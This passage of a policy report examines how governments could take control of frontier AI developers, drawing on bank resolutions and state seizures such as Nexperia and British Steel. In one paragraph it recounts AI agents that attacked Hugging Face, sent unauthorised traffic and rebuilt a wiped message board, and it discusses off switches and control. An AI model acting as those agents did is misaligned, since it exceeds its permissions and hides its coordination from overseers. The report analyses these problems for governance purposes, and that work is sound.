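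The evidence that splitting Lehman stopped its companies from working is much stronger than any estimate of how much the split cost. Fleming and Sarkar cite an estimate that the abrupt filing cost creditors as much as $75 billion, but they put much of the blame on poor planning. Lehman's managers avoided preparing for bankruptcy because they feared that preparing would bring it about, and they hired bankruptcy lawyers only five days before the filing. Much of the estimate is lost income from derivatives, and some of that loss may not be real, because trading partners overstated claims that the court later reduced.

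### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology start-ups, was also split up by legal entity, but with much less confusion. Nearly all of the group's business was in one American bank. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and the next day California's regulator closed the bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

The FDIC first moved only the American bank's insured deposits to a new institution. Over the weekend the government decided to protect all its depositors, and on Monday the FDIC put all the deposits and nearly all the assets into a bridge bank. Customers could use their accounts again that morning. Two weeks later First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, took over the deposits and bought about $72 billion of the assets at a discount of $16.5 billion. About $90 billion of securities and other assets stayed with the FDIC.

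**The British subsidiary.** The British business was a branch of the American bank until August 2022, when it became a separate company with its own capital, board and licence. On the Friday evening, the Bank of England said it intended to put the company into insolvency. Instead, by Monday morning it had used its resolution powers to sell the company, which had deposits of about £6.7 billion, to HSBC for £1. HSBC took on none of the American parents' debts.

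The FDIC took over Silicon Valley Bank but not its parent, SVB Financial Group, which filed for bankruptcy in New York on 17 March and later sold its investment bank and its venture capital business. The parent had kept almost $2 billion in cash at the bank. The FDIC held on to the money because it believed it might have claims against the parent, and the parent sued to get it back. As in Lehman's case, a company had trouble reaching its cash because another company in the group held it.

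**The other foreign businesses.** The bank's branches in Canada, Germany and the Cayman Islands were legally part of the American bank, but the Canadian and German banking regulators acted on their own. Canada's took control of the Canadian branch's assets on the Sunday, and Germany's froze payments at the German branch on the Monday. The American guarantee did not cover depositors at the Cayman branch, who became ordinary creditors of the receivership. In China, a separate bank that Silicon Valley Bank half owned kept operating with its own balance sheet.

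This was not a planned MPE resolution, because no plan had assigned each part of the group to an authority in advance. The bank did have a plan, but as Gould pointed out, its failure did not follow that plan. Some of the success was due to circumstances. The US government guaranteed the American deposits, the foreign businesses were small, and HSBC was willing to buy the British one at two days' notice.

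Even so, converting the British branch into a company probably made a large difference. The company had shares that the Bank of England could sell and a balance sheet that HSBC could inspect over a weekend, and a branch would have had neither. But a separate company also needs its own resources. Lehman's London broker was a separate company too, and it could not pay its staff without money from New York.

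### When national authorities cooperate

If separation is so expensive, authorities might do better to agree on a single point of entry and share a group's resources. Bolton and Oehmke use a mathematical model to work out when authorities would make such an agreement and when they would keep it.

The model has one bank group with a subsidiary in each of two countries. In a crisis both subsidiaries are short of cash, but one of them receives an extra amount, Δ. Under SPE that subsidiary sends half of Δ to the other one abroad, while under MPE it keeps all of it. If the group splits up, each subsidiary loses part of its future value because it no longer has the group's shared services. Each subsidiary's expected future value is p₂V if the group stays together and λp₂V if it splits, where λ is at most 1. A low λ means the subsidiaries depend heavily on each other.

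In this model, each country's authority cares only about value in its own country and can always ring-fence the extra cash. MPE can be the better choice only because there are two authorities, since a single authority responsible for both countries would always do better with SPE. Under SPE, the group would need less loss-absorbing capital, because its subsidiaries could support each other, and it would never lose its shared services.

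Once a crisis has started, the authority with the extra cash compares what it would have to send abroad with what its own subsidiary would lose in a split. It refuses to pay if

Δ/2 > (1 − λ)p₂V.

Suppose the extra cash is 20, each subsidiary has an expected future value of 50, and a split would destroy 10 per cent of that value. The authority would have to send 10 abroad to avoid a loss of 5, so it keeps the money. If a split would instead destroy 30 per cent, or 15, the authority would send the 10.

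Before a crisis, the authorities do not know which of them will have to pay. Each compares the transfers it expects to make with the benefits of SPE. The condition for both to agree is

(Δ/2)(1 − p₁)|θ₁ − θ₂| ≤ γΔ/2 + min[S, (1 − p₁ + γ)(1 − λ)p₂V].

The left side is the net transfer that one country expects to make. The chance of a crisis is 1 − p₁, and θ₁ and θ₂ are each country's chances of being the one with the extra cash. The right side is each country's benefit from SPE, which lets banks issue more deposits and other safe short-term debt and avoids the cost of a split. The value to society of each extra unit of that debt is γ. The cost of a split is the smaller of S, the cost of building duplicate systems in advance, and the expected loss from doing without them.

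To continue the example, suppose a crisis has a 10 per cent chance of happening, γ is 0.01 and duplicate systems cost 1 for each subsidiary. Each country gains 0.1 from the extra safe debt and 0.55 from avoiding a split, or 0.65 in total. If the chances of having the extra cash are 70 and 30 per cent, the first country expects to pay a net 0.4, so it agrees to SPE. At 90 and 10 per cent, it expects to pay a net 0.8 and refuses.

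In the 70–30 case, both authorities sign the agreement, but the one with the cash then breaks it because it still has to pay 10 to save 5. This is the worst outcome in the model. The group relied on sharing, so it didn't put enough loss-absorbing capital in each country. The authorities must now choose between a disorderly failure and a public bailout. MPE would have been better because each country would already have had the capital it needed.

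Bolton and Oehmke find that a mixture is better still. Under it, the authorities limit the transfer to the most the paying country would willingly make, which is 5 in the example. Each subsidiary issues less short-term debt, and the group places more loss-absorbing capital in each country to make up the difference. Large American banks do something similar when the parent lends part of its money to subsidiaries in advance.

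Money and Banking also warns that the foreign authority may act first if it expects the home authority to keep the money. It may write down its subsidiary's debt to the parent, imposing losses on the parent before they are necessary. Cooperation can then fail even though neither side wanted to be the first to break the agreement.

#### How far to trust the model

The model simplifies by assuming that the group can always set aside enough loss-absorbing capital, that one authority cannot pay the other to join an SPE agreement, and that a split always destroys the same share of value in both countries. It also excludes runs in which depositors withdraw money only because they expect others to do so. The assumption that authorities completely ignore foreign losses matters less, because the results hold as long as authorities care less about foreign losses than domestic ones.

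Two European rescues in 2008 show that authorities can either split a troubled cross-border group or support it jointly. Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch group, was split along national lines when the Dutch government bought the Dutch businesses and Belgium took over the Belgian bank. According to the BIS report, the two countries' supervisors had worked together for years but still disagreed about how serious and urgent the problem was. In the same weeks, Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee the borrowing of Dexia, a cross-border bank. They divided the guarantee 60.5, 36.5 and 3 per cent, roughly in line with the shareholdings of investors and public bodies in each country.

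Both outcomes are possible in the model, but neither case tests it, because nobody measured what a split would have cost either bank and the governments were arranging publicly funded rescues rather than resolutions. Fortis also suggests that two authorities can look at the same bank and disagree about the facts, a possibility the model leaves out.

### Preparing to separate

In the model, shared services keep both countries in an SPE agreement because both lose if the group splits. In an MPE resolution, the separate parts can't work because they depend on those services. A bank that builds duplicate systems therefore makes MPE safer, but it also gives each authority less reason to cooperate in a crisis.

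A bank that plans for SPE also needs to prepare for separation, because a subsidiary's losses may be larger than the parent can absorb. The FSB therefore wants SPE plans to identify which parts authorities could resolve separately if SPE failed, and to make the most essential functions easy to detach. Under either strategy, an authority can take over one part and keep it working only if that part already has the money, people, systems and records it needs, or contracts for them that will stay in force after the takeover.

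## At which company have governments taken control outside banking?

Governments have also taken control of companies that were not banks, without a resolution plan to follow. They used an old emergency law, passed a new one in a hurry, or acted without a statute. In the five cases below, they took control at different levels of the corporate group, from the machinery of an operating company to the shares of a parent.

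| Case | Where the government entered | Legal instrument | What stayed out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US steel mills, 1952 | The operating companies' plants | Presidential order without a statute | Wages, and then the mills themselves |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Each company, neither of which had a parent | Conservatorship under a new statute | Very little |
| Gazprom Germania, 2022 | German holding company | Trusteeship under foreign trade law | Gas from the Russian parent |
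| British Steel, 2025 | Operating company | Act of Parliament passed in a day | The owner's shares and money |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Two Dutch parent companies | Ministerial order, plus separate court measures | Five Chinese subsidiaries |

### Directing the operating company

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike over pay. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer kept the existing managers and told the president of each company to serve as operating manager for the United States, under Sawyer's direction. Under Truman's order, the managers went on collecting and spending money in their companies' names, and the companies could still pay dividends and interest.

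The government had taken control of the plants but left the companies' shares and boards alone. It therefore depended on executives who obeyed under protest while their companies sued to end the seizure. In May the Supreme Court let the government keep the mills while it considered the case, but barred Sawyer from changing pay or working conditions unless the companies and the union agreed. Because the dispute was about pay, this order denied the government the power it most needed.

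The court decided *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* on 2 June, by six votes to three, and the companies got their mills back. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's power to seize the mills had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave it to him. In 1947 Congress had considered seizure as a way to deal with strikes and rejected it. Two other statutes did let the government take property, but the administration admitted that it had not met their conditions. The steelworkers went on strike at once and stayed out for more than seven weeks.

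Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. He put the steel seizure in the last group.

*Youngstown* restricts a president who acts alone but leaves Congress free to authorise a takeover. That is a problem for Ackerman's proposal to seize AI companies under the Defense Production Act. In 1952 the Act contained a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse the following year. The president can still use the Act to put government orders ahead of private ones and to allocate materials, but seizing a company would probably need a new statute.

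The British government got a statute before taking control of British Steel, which in April 2025 ran the country's last two blast furnaces, at Scunthorpe in northern England. The company's Chinese owner, Jingye, said the business was losing about £700,000 a day, and ministers said Jingye had stopped ordering enough raw materials. A blast furnace that cools down is very expensive, and sometimes impossible, to restart. Parliament met on a Saturday and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in one day.

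The Act lets a minister direct how a steel company uses particular assets, such as a furnace, if the company has stopped using them or might soon stop. If the company disobeys, officials can act in its place and enter its premises by force, and the people responsible can go to prison. At Scunthorpe, the government paid for coal and iron ore, and the furnaces stayed lit.

Jingye still owned the company at the end of 2025, however. The Act let ministers run the furnaces, but not sell the company or make Jingye pay the running costs. By late 2025 the government had spent more than £200 million on raw materials, wages and other bills, and at the end of the year ministers were still looking for a permanent solution.

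### Taking over the owners' powers

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders and guarantee investors against default. In 2008 they owned or guaranteed about half of the country's mortgages and were running out of capital. Congress passed a rescue law in July. In September their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, became their conservator with the consent of both boards. A conservator runs a company to preserve it rather than wind it up.

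The statute gave the regulator "all rights, titles, powers, and privileges" of each company and of its shareholders, directors and officers. The regulator could now act as the shareholders' meeting, board and management, although no shares had changed hands. It replaced both chief executives, stopped dividends on existing shares and left most of the staff in place. The Treasury promised capital and received a new class of preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9 per cent of the ordinary shares for almost nothing.

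This gave the government about as much control as it could hope for, because each company was its own top company, did nearly all its business itself and operated in one country. The statute also barred courts from restraining the regulator's use of its powers. In 2012 the regulator and the Treasury agreed that almost all future profits would go to the Treasury. Private shareholders, whose shares still traded, sued, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) that the regulator had acted within its statutory powers.

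Ending the conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac has proved much harder than starting them. Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary in 2008, called the arrangement a "time out", but both companies were still in conservatorship at the end of 2025.

Germany also used shareholder powers, but at a holding company with a foreign owner. Gazprom Germania, based in Berlin, belonged to Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company. The German company's subsidiaries supplied gas to German customers and ran the country's largest gas storage facility. At the end of March 2022, five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Gazprom transferred Gazprom Germania to a little-known Russian firm, which ordered its liquidation. On 4 April, the German economy ministry used foreign trade law to make the energy regulator, the Federal Network Agency, trustee of Gazprom Germania until the end of September. The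 agency received the shareholder's voting rights and could appoint, dismiss and instruct the managers.

Those votes extended down to subsidiaries in several countries, as they would in a single-point-of-entry resolution, but they gave Germany no power over Gazprom, which supplied the gas. On 11 May Russia imposed sanctions on Gazprom Germania and many of its subsidiaries, which stopped Russian companies from dealing with them. The next day Robert Habeck, the economy minister, told parliament that some subsidiaries were no longer receiving Russian gas but could find alternatives on the market.

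The alternatives were expensive. The German government lent the company billions of euros, renamed it SEFE (Securing Energy for Europe) and became its owner in November 2022. The European Commission allowed the state aid on the condition that Germany sell most of its stake by the end of 2028.

### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips in very large numbers, mainly for cars and consumer electronics. Its head office is in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. Wingtech, a Chinese company listed in Shanghai, bought the group between 2018 and 2020 and holds it through a subsidiary, Yuching Holding. Yuching owns two Dutch parent companies, Nexperia Holding B.V. and Nexperia B.V., which own the factories and sales companies in Europe and Asia.

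No single country contains the whole production process. *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament from the Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs, explains that most of the wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, come from Germany and Britain. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut the wafers into chips, which they package and test, so the company needs both stages to supply its customers.

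#### The order and the court case

In September 2025 the minister, Vincent Karremans, believed that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was stripping the company of its assets. According to the letter, Zhang was moving equipment, money and know-how to a foreign firm he controlled outside the group, and there were plans to close or shrink the European sites once enough had moved. Zhang was also Wingtech's controlling shareholder. Techzine's *Nexperia live blog* reports, citing court documents, that he pushed for $200 million of wafer orders from a firm he had founded, when Nexperia needed $70 million to $80 million.

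On 30 September Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. Formally, it applied worldwide. Wingtech said it covered Nexperia and its 30 global entities, including all subsidiaries, branches and offices, according to Yicai Global's *Nexperia Execs Seek Court Order to Shift Wingtech’s Control of Dutch Unit*.

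Normal production could continue, but the minister could block or reverse harmful decisions. Karremans told parliament that this was not a takeover, because the state would only review decisions and stop some of them. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that the Act does not explain the powers he described or set criteria for using them, which seems to leave a minister wide discretion.

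A court made the actual change of control. On 1 October, three Nexperia executives asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles disputes within companies, to investigate the two Dutch parent companies and intervene in the meantime. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and put all but one of the shares under an administrator.

*Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, a summary by the Dutch judiciary (Rechtspraak), explains that Yuching still owns the shares but has temporarily lost its voting majority. Yuching kept one share so that it could attend shareholder meetings and see shareholder information. The court separated control rights from economic rights without expropriating anyone.

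The Dutch government (2025) said that it had not decided these measures and was not responsible for them, although the state joined the case to explain its order. The court also said that the order had played no role in its decision. This matters for any government that hopes to copy the method, because the temporary director and the administrator have to run Nexperia in the company's interests, and the minister cannot instruct them to do otherwise.

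#### How the Chinese subsidiaries broke away

On 4 October the Chinese government began requiring a licence for exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Some customers ran short of chips and had to halt production. Techzine cites reports that Wingtech told staff in China in writing to follow only instructions from the Chinese business and ignore those from the Netherlands. By 23 October the Chinese business was selling only within China and only in yuan.

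Three days later the Dutch side stopped sending it wafers, saying that local managers had broken the agreed payment terms. In a statement the following May, Nexperia (2026) also accused the Chinese managers of refusing wafer deliveries, ignoring lawful instructions, opening unauthorised bank accounts and misappropriating company seals. A document stamped with a Chinese company's official seal generally binds the company, so a parent that has lost the seals will struggle to act in its subsidiary's name, even if it owns every share.

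Wingtech blamed the Dutch side, accusing it of conspiring to build a supply chain without China and to exclude the owner permanently. The Dutch intervention came first, followed by China's export controls and then the Dutch wafer stoppage, but this sequence does not establish who was responsible.

Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after seven weeks, because China had begun to approve exports again. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites. The company stayed split because Wingtech wanted its votes back and the court was still withholding them. In December the Chinese business told customers that it had enough Chinese wafers for all of 2026. By August 2026 it had set up complete supply chains inside China for two kinds of chip, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026).

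#### Two companies in practice

Nexperia B.V. has since removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts, with effect from 1 October 2025, because it no longer has actual control of them. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that the losses include $448 million written off goodwill, the premium a buyer pays above the value of a company's separate assets. The Dutch parent also could not get figures from these companies. Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026) reports that Nexperia supplied Wingtech with information for Wingtech's accounts but received nothing useful in return.

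The rest of the group has kept operating. Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $389 million, up 9.3 per cent on the previous quarter. That is an annual rate of about $1.56 billion, roughly a quarter below the 2025 total of $2.04 billion, which included the Chinese subsidiaries for nine months.

Wingtech has lost more, with its revenue falling 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). In May it filed a suit in the Chinese city of Dongguan against Nexperia and its managers, seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of control. In August the Dongguan court froze Nexperia's shares in the five subsidiaries. Nexperia (2026) replied that the freeze did not affect its operations because it had no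 control over those companies.

The two sides also went to court over intellectual property. Nexperia B.V. is the registered owner of the patents and trademarks that the group uses worldwide, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). On 2 November a court in The Hague barred the main Chinese subsidiary from using a Chinese judgment to limit those rights, but the injunction covers only the EU. The same day, the Dongguan court issued a ruling that Wingtech could use to stop Nexperia from selling intellectual property or other assets.

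On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in China and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. It also confirmed that the officials it had appointed could look for investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that, by Wingtech's account, the penalty for breaching most of the obligations is €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million. In Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), Wingtech says that the ruling has no legal effect in China and that it will appeal. The fines may still push Wingtech to comply if it has assets that a Dutch creditor can reach, or if it wants to do business in Europe again.

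Wingtech says the officials proposed a permanent split called "Two Circles". Under that proposal, Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies, and outside investors would take control of the rest, leaving Wingtech a minority stake in it. The officials deny that they are currently trying to divide Nexperia, but they describe the Chinese subsidiaries as already separate in practice. In November, Stefan Tilger, the interim chief executive, still thought a reunion was possible. He said Wingtech should be compensated if the split became permanent, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

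#### Why the parent's reach ended in China

Entry at the Dutch parents kept most of this cross-border group together. The factories in Germany and Britain stayed with the Nijmegen headquarters, and the plants in Malaysia and the Philippines kept delivering as usual, so a border alone did not break the parent's control. In China, however, where the displaced owner was based, local managers sided with it, and the government and courts did not help the Dutch parent enforce its rights as a shareholder.

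In the three-company AI group in the first section, TopCo could vote out LabCo's directors, and the new board could instruct the engineers. This works only if banks, registries and courts recognise the new directors and staff obey them. They probably will when the subsidiary is in the authority's own country. In another country, it depends on the local government, and the Netherlands had no advance agreement with China like those the FSB wants between bank regulators. The Dutch government also could not have added a second point of entry at the Chinese subsidiaries, because only a Chinese authority could take them over.

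Nexperia also shows that mutual dependence does not always keep a group together. In Bolton and Oehmke's model of banks, two countries are more likely to keep a group together when a split would destroy a lot of value in both. Nexperia's European and Chinese factories depended on each other almost completely, and the group still split. The model covers transfers of cash between regulators who care about economic value, so Nexperia's dispute over ownership and strategic technology is a poor test of it. Dependence did have some effect, since China began to allow exports again within weeks. But each side then spent a year building what it had lacked, and now has less reason to reunite.

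The intervention has so far kept chip production and knowledge in Europe, as Karremans wanted, but it failed to secure the supply of chips in the short term because it set off the shortage he wanted to avoid. He told parliament that without the intervention, Nexperia's European wafer production would soon have disappeared. Nobody can check that prediction, although it fits a report in the Dutch newspaper NRC, cited by Techzine, that Wingtech had been preparing to move about 500 patent families to China.

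### The case against state control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes or profit-sharing. He thinks an industry learns through competition which products, business models and companies work. A government that part-owns AI companies would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop, and he expects this to make the market stagnate. He also fears for free speech. To address AI's risks, he prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to every company.

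The five cases provide little evidence about innovation, because steel, gas, mortgages and simple chips change much more slowly than AI. His argument is strongest against permanent ownership, where officials would face these choices year after year. It is weaker against a temporary order like the Dutch one, which left the choice of products to the company. But even that limited order provoked retaliation that did far more damage than the order itself, and a government that takes control of an AI developer with foreign owners or suppliers could face similar retaliation.

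Supporters of intervention reply that general taxes and rules do not help when an owner is about to destroy something the country cannot easily replace. Karremans told parliament that nationalisation had been the only realistic alternative to emergency powers and that he had to act fast. British ministers argued that the Scunthorpe furnaces would otherwise have gone out, and Germany had to stop the liquidation of a company that ran its largest gas store. These are good reasons for a government to act quickly. Dutch lawmakers broadly accepted Karremans' reasons but asked why he had not consulted European partners or waited for the court.

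Klaassen is more concerned with how the state gets out again. She describes the US government's shareholdings as bids for control "without an exit strategy". The first was in the American chipmaker Intel, where the government acquired 433 million shares, or 9.9 per cent, in August 2025. It paid $8.9 billion, much of it in grants that Intel was already due to receive. The government became Intel's largest shareholder, but Intel said at the time that the government would have no board seat and would vote with the board on most matters. The stake is therefore weak evidence of a bid for formal control, though a company may still listen carefully to a shareholder that also regulates it.

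Defenders of public stakes can cite General Motors as evidence that the government is able to sell its shares. It sold the last of its stock in the carmaker in 2013, about four years after rescuing it. Some defenders want the government to keep its shares. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders under which the public would take half of every "systemically important" AI company, including chipmakers, and every American would receive an annual payment. If the aim is to share profits, the government has to keep the shares, but it may not need control. Klaassen's objection applies mainly to stakes that the government holds to influence a company.

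The cases outside banking mostly support her view on exits. The steel seizure lasted less than two months, but only because the Supreme Court ended it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still under government control 17 years after their "time out" began. A bridge company for a failed bank group has both a legal time limit and a plan for handing it to private owners. A time limit alone is weaker protection. Germany's trusteeship over Gazprom Germania was due to end in less than six months, but the government extended it and then became the company's owner.

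## What must be controlled to control a frontier model?

Germany took control of Gazprom Germania and still had to find gas elsewhere, because the gas belonged to the Russian parent. A government that took control of an AI developer could likewise find that another company holds something it needs. It first has to know what is needed to run, change or shut down a frontier model, and then which company holds each of those things.

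### What an authority would need

Six items matter most for controlling a frontier model. No statute or official plan lists them in this form, so the table is an inference from ordinary company law and from how developers work.

| Item | Usual holder | What reaches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every copy of the model weights | The lab that trains the model, and often affiliates and cloud hosts | A share transfer for copies inside the group; a contract or a direct order for copies outside it |
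| Rights in code and data | The lab, or a parent that owns the group's intellectual property; outside licensors own some | A share transfer for what the group owns; a contract for what it licenses |
| Computing power | Usually an outside cloud company, sometimes an affiliate with its own data centres | A contract, or an order if the supplier refuses |
| Staff who can run and change the model | The operating company that employs them | A share transfer changes who manages them, but they can still resign |
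| Customer access points | The lab or a sales company, and any cloud company that resells the model | A share transfer inside the group; a contract or an order for resellers |
| Power to stop training | The lab's managers and engineers, and the cloud host, which can switch off the machines | A share transfer, slowly; an order, faster |

Weights differ from the assets a bank authority has to secure because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, whereas a copy of a bank's loan records does not entitle its holder to collect the loans. Developers need copies of the weights on the machines that serve customers, in backups and in research systems, and these copies may be in data centres owned by several companies. If a developer has published the weights, an authority that takes over the company cannot recall them.

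An authority needs only one copy of a model's weights to use it, but has to find every copy to stop others from using it. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government with the weights "commands the capability on its own terms", because it no longer depends on a supplier's usage policy, finances or security clearances. Grogan is writing about openly published models, but the point applies equally to weights that a government has seized. To use the model, a government also needs computers to run it on, and it will fall behind unless it has people who can train a successor.

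Some of what those people know is valuable in itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a developer may have an algorithmic secret, such as a better training method, that would let a foreign rival build powerful models. An authority could secure every copy of the weights and still lose such a secret when an engineer left.

Staff who stay may not fully understand the system either. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts the findings of a scientific panel set up by the United Nations on the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. The company wiped a message board that its AI agents had been using, but the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.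 An official who took charge without those engineers would have understood even less.

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control (whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system) from institutional control (whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so). A takeover supplies the authority, but it does not create a working off switch, and a newly appointed director may lack the information to know when to use one.

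### How control passes down an ownership chain

An authority may enter a corporate group several levels above the company that holds the weights, so it has to work out how much control a stake in the higher company gives it over the lower one.

Economic rights multiply along the chain. Suppose an investor owns 40 per cent of TopCo, which owns 60 per cent of LabCo. If LabCo pays out profits of 100, TopCo receives 60 and the investor's share of that is 24. Votes don't multiply, because TopCo casts all its votes in LabCo as a block. Economists who study corporate ownership often measure control by the weakest link, meaning the smallest voting stake in the chain, which here is 40 per cent. For a chain of stakes s₁ to sₙ, the rules are:

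Economic share = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Control share = the smallest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ

An investor with more than one route to the same company adds up its holdings from each route. If this investor also owned 10 per cent of LabCo directly, it would have 34 per cent of the economic rights and 50 per cent of the control.

The two measures can differ widely in a long chain. An investor with 51 per cent at each of three levels receives only about 13 per cent of the bottom company's profits, but can outvote everyone else at every level.

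The control figure is a rough guide, because a company's board either answers to a shareholder or does not. A holder of 40 per cent loses every vote if one opponent has the other 60 per cent. If the other shareholders are scattered and only 70 per cent of votes are cast, the same holder wins with 40 of every 70 votes cast. An authority cannot rely on low turnout during a contested takeover, so it should look for a majority at every link in the ownership chain.

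The weakest-link rule fails if it counts ordinary shares when someone has a special right to appoint directors. Suppose LabCo's founder holds a special share with the sole right to choose LabCo's board. The investor still receives 24 per cent of the profits, and the rule still gives the investor 40 per cent control. But the investor has no control over LabCo, because TopCo cannot appoint any of its directors. An authority that took over the whole of TopCo would not control LabCo either. Counting only votes for directors corrects the error, since TopCo's link to LabCo is then zero.

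Other arrangements are harder to express as a percentage. An investor with a veto over the sale of the weights can block a transfer but cannot order one. A nonprofit usually has no shares, so an authority cannot take control of one by buying or seizing shares. At Nexperia, the Dutch parents lost control of their Chinese subsidiaries even though they kept their shares in them.

### A test for choosing where to enter

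The three-step test below combines the list of items with the rules for ownership chains. It is new, and no regulator uses it.

1. Decide what the authority wants to achieve, and list the items it needs for that.
2. For each company it could enter, trace the reach. This includes what the company holds, what it can obtain by appointing directors further down, and what it can demand under contracts that survive the takeover.
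3. Find the smallest set of companies whose combined reach covers the whole list.

The group suits a single point of entry if one company is enough, and needs multiple points of entry if the smallest set has two or more. The third step is a set cover problem, which becomes difficult to solve with hundreds of companies, but four companies allow only 15 combinations.

In an invented group, TopCo wholly owns two subsidiaries, LabCo and ResearchCo. TopCo owns the rights in the group's code and data and licenses them to both subsidiaries. LabCo is in the same country as TopCo. It has one copy of the model's weights, employs the engineers who run the model and sells access to customers. ResearchCo is abroad. It has a second copy of the weights and employs the team training the next model. Each subsidiary has its own contract to rent computers from HostCo, an independent cloud company in TopCo's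 country.

The authority in TopCo's country wants to keep the current model running, halt training of the next one and secure both copies of the weights.

| What the authority needs | Enter TopCo | Enter LabCo | Enter ResearchCo | Enter HostCo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LabCo's weights, staff and customers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ResearchCo's weights and staff | If the foreign country cooperates | No | Yes | No |
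| Rights in code and data | Yes | Licence only | Licence only | No |
| Computers for the current model | If the contract survives | If the contract survives | No | Yes |
| A halt to training | If the foreign country cooperates | No | Yes | Yes, on HostCo's machines |

HostCo stores the files but has no right to use them, so entry there brings only the machines.

If the foreign country recognises ResearchCo's new directors and LabCo's cloud contract survives, taking control of TopCo alone is enough to control everything on the list. Each of the following changes would alter that conclusion.

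**The cloud contract.** Suppose LabCo's contract lets HostCo withdraw when control of LabCo changes, and HostCo does so. The smallest set of companies that must be controlled is now TopCo and HostCo. But taking over a cloud company, with all its other customers, is an extreme way to keep one customer's machines running. An order telling HostCo to continue the service would also keep them running, if the law allowed it.

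If the foreign country does not recognise the new directors, the authority cannot control ResearchCo through TopCo. It then needs its foreign counterpart to enter ResearchCo, which makes two points of entry under two governments. If the foreign government sides with ResearchCo's managers instead, no combination of entry points gives the authority control of the model. HostCo could still switch off the training run, but ResearchCo would keep its copy of the weights and could rent other computers.

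If LabCo's founder holds a special share that carries the sole right to appoint LabCo's directors, entry at TopCo no longer gives the authority control of LabCo, even though TopCo owns all of LabCo's ordinary shares. The authority has to enter both companies.

What must be controlled also depends on what the authority wants to do first. An authority that only wanted to keep the current model running could enter LabCo alone, as long as TopCo did not end the licence and HostCo kept supplying the computers. This would take less from the owners than entry at the top. Halting training and securing every copy would require control of more than LabCo.

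The test has two weaknesses. It counts every entry as equal, even though taking over HostCo would disrupt far more people than taking over ResearchCo. A better version would weight each entry by the disruption it would cause and look for the set with the lowest total. The test also ignores time. If employees heard about the takeover a day early, one of them could make another copy of the weights, and the list would be out of date before the takeover began.

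### Which bank preparations carry over?

Most of the preparations for resolving a bank would also help in taking control of an AI group, including service contracts that survive a change of control, agreements on shared staff and systems, and advance promises of foreign cooperation.

Loss-absorbing debt would not help an authority take over a solvent lab, because cancelling TopCo's bonds would not give the authority control of a copy of the weights abroad. The authority would still need cash from the first day to pay the staff and the cloud company.

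Unlike a bank takeover, taking legal control of an AI company also requires an up-to-date record of where every copy of the weights is and who can use it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a much simpler register. It would require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and the official contacts for inquiries, and to renew it every year, or sooner if ownership of a frontier model changed hands.

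If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement would list everyone with a beneficial interest of 5 per cent or more, including former owners from the past five years. For a publicly traded developer or parent, the threshold is 50 per cent, so the statement might name nobody. The statement would not have to show who can appoint the directors, which affiliate holds the weights or which cloud company runs them. An authority could not use the statement to complete even the second step of the test.

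### A plan for failed AI companies

*The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a proposal from the American think tank New Consensus, would apply the bank model to AI companies that become insolvent. A council of agency heads would designate the companies that hospitals, banks and public agencies could not quickly replace. If a designated company failed, a new agency called FDIC-Tech would remove its managers and keep its services running. The agency would take on the senior debt and own all the equity, and the old shareholders would get nothing.

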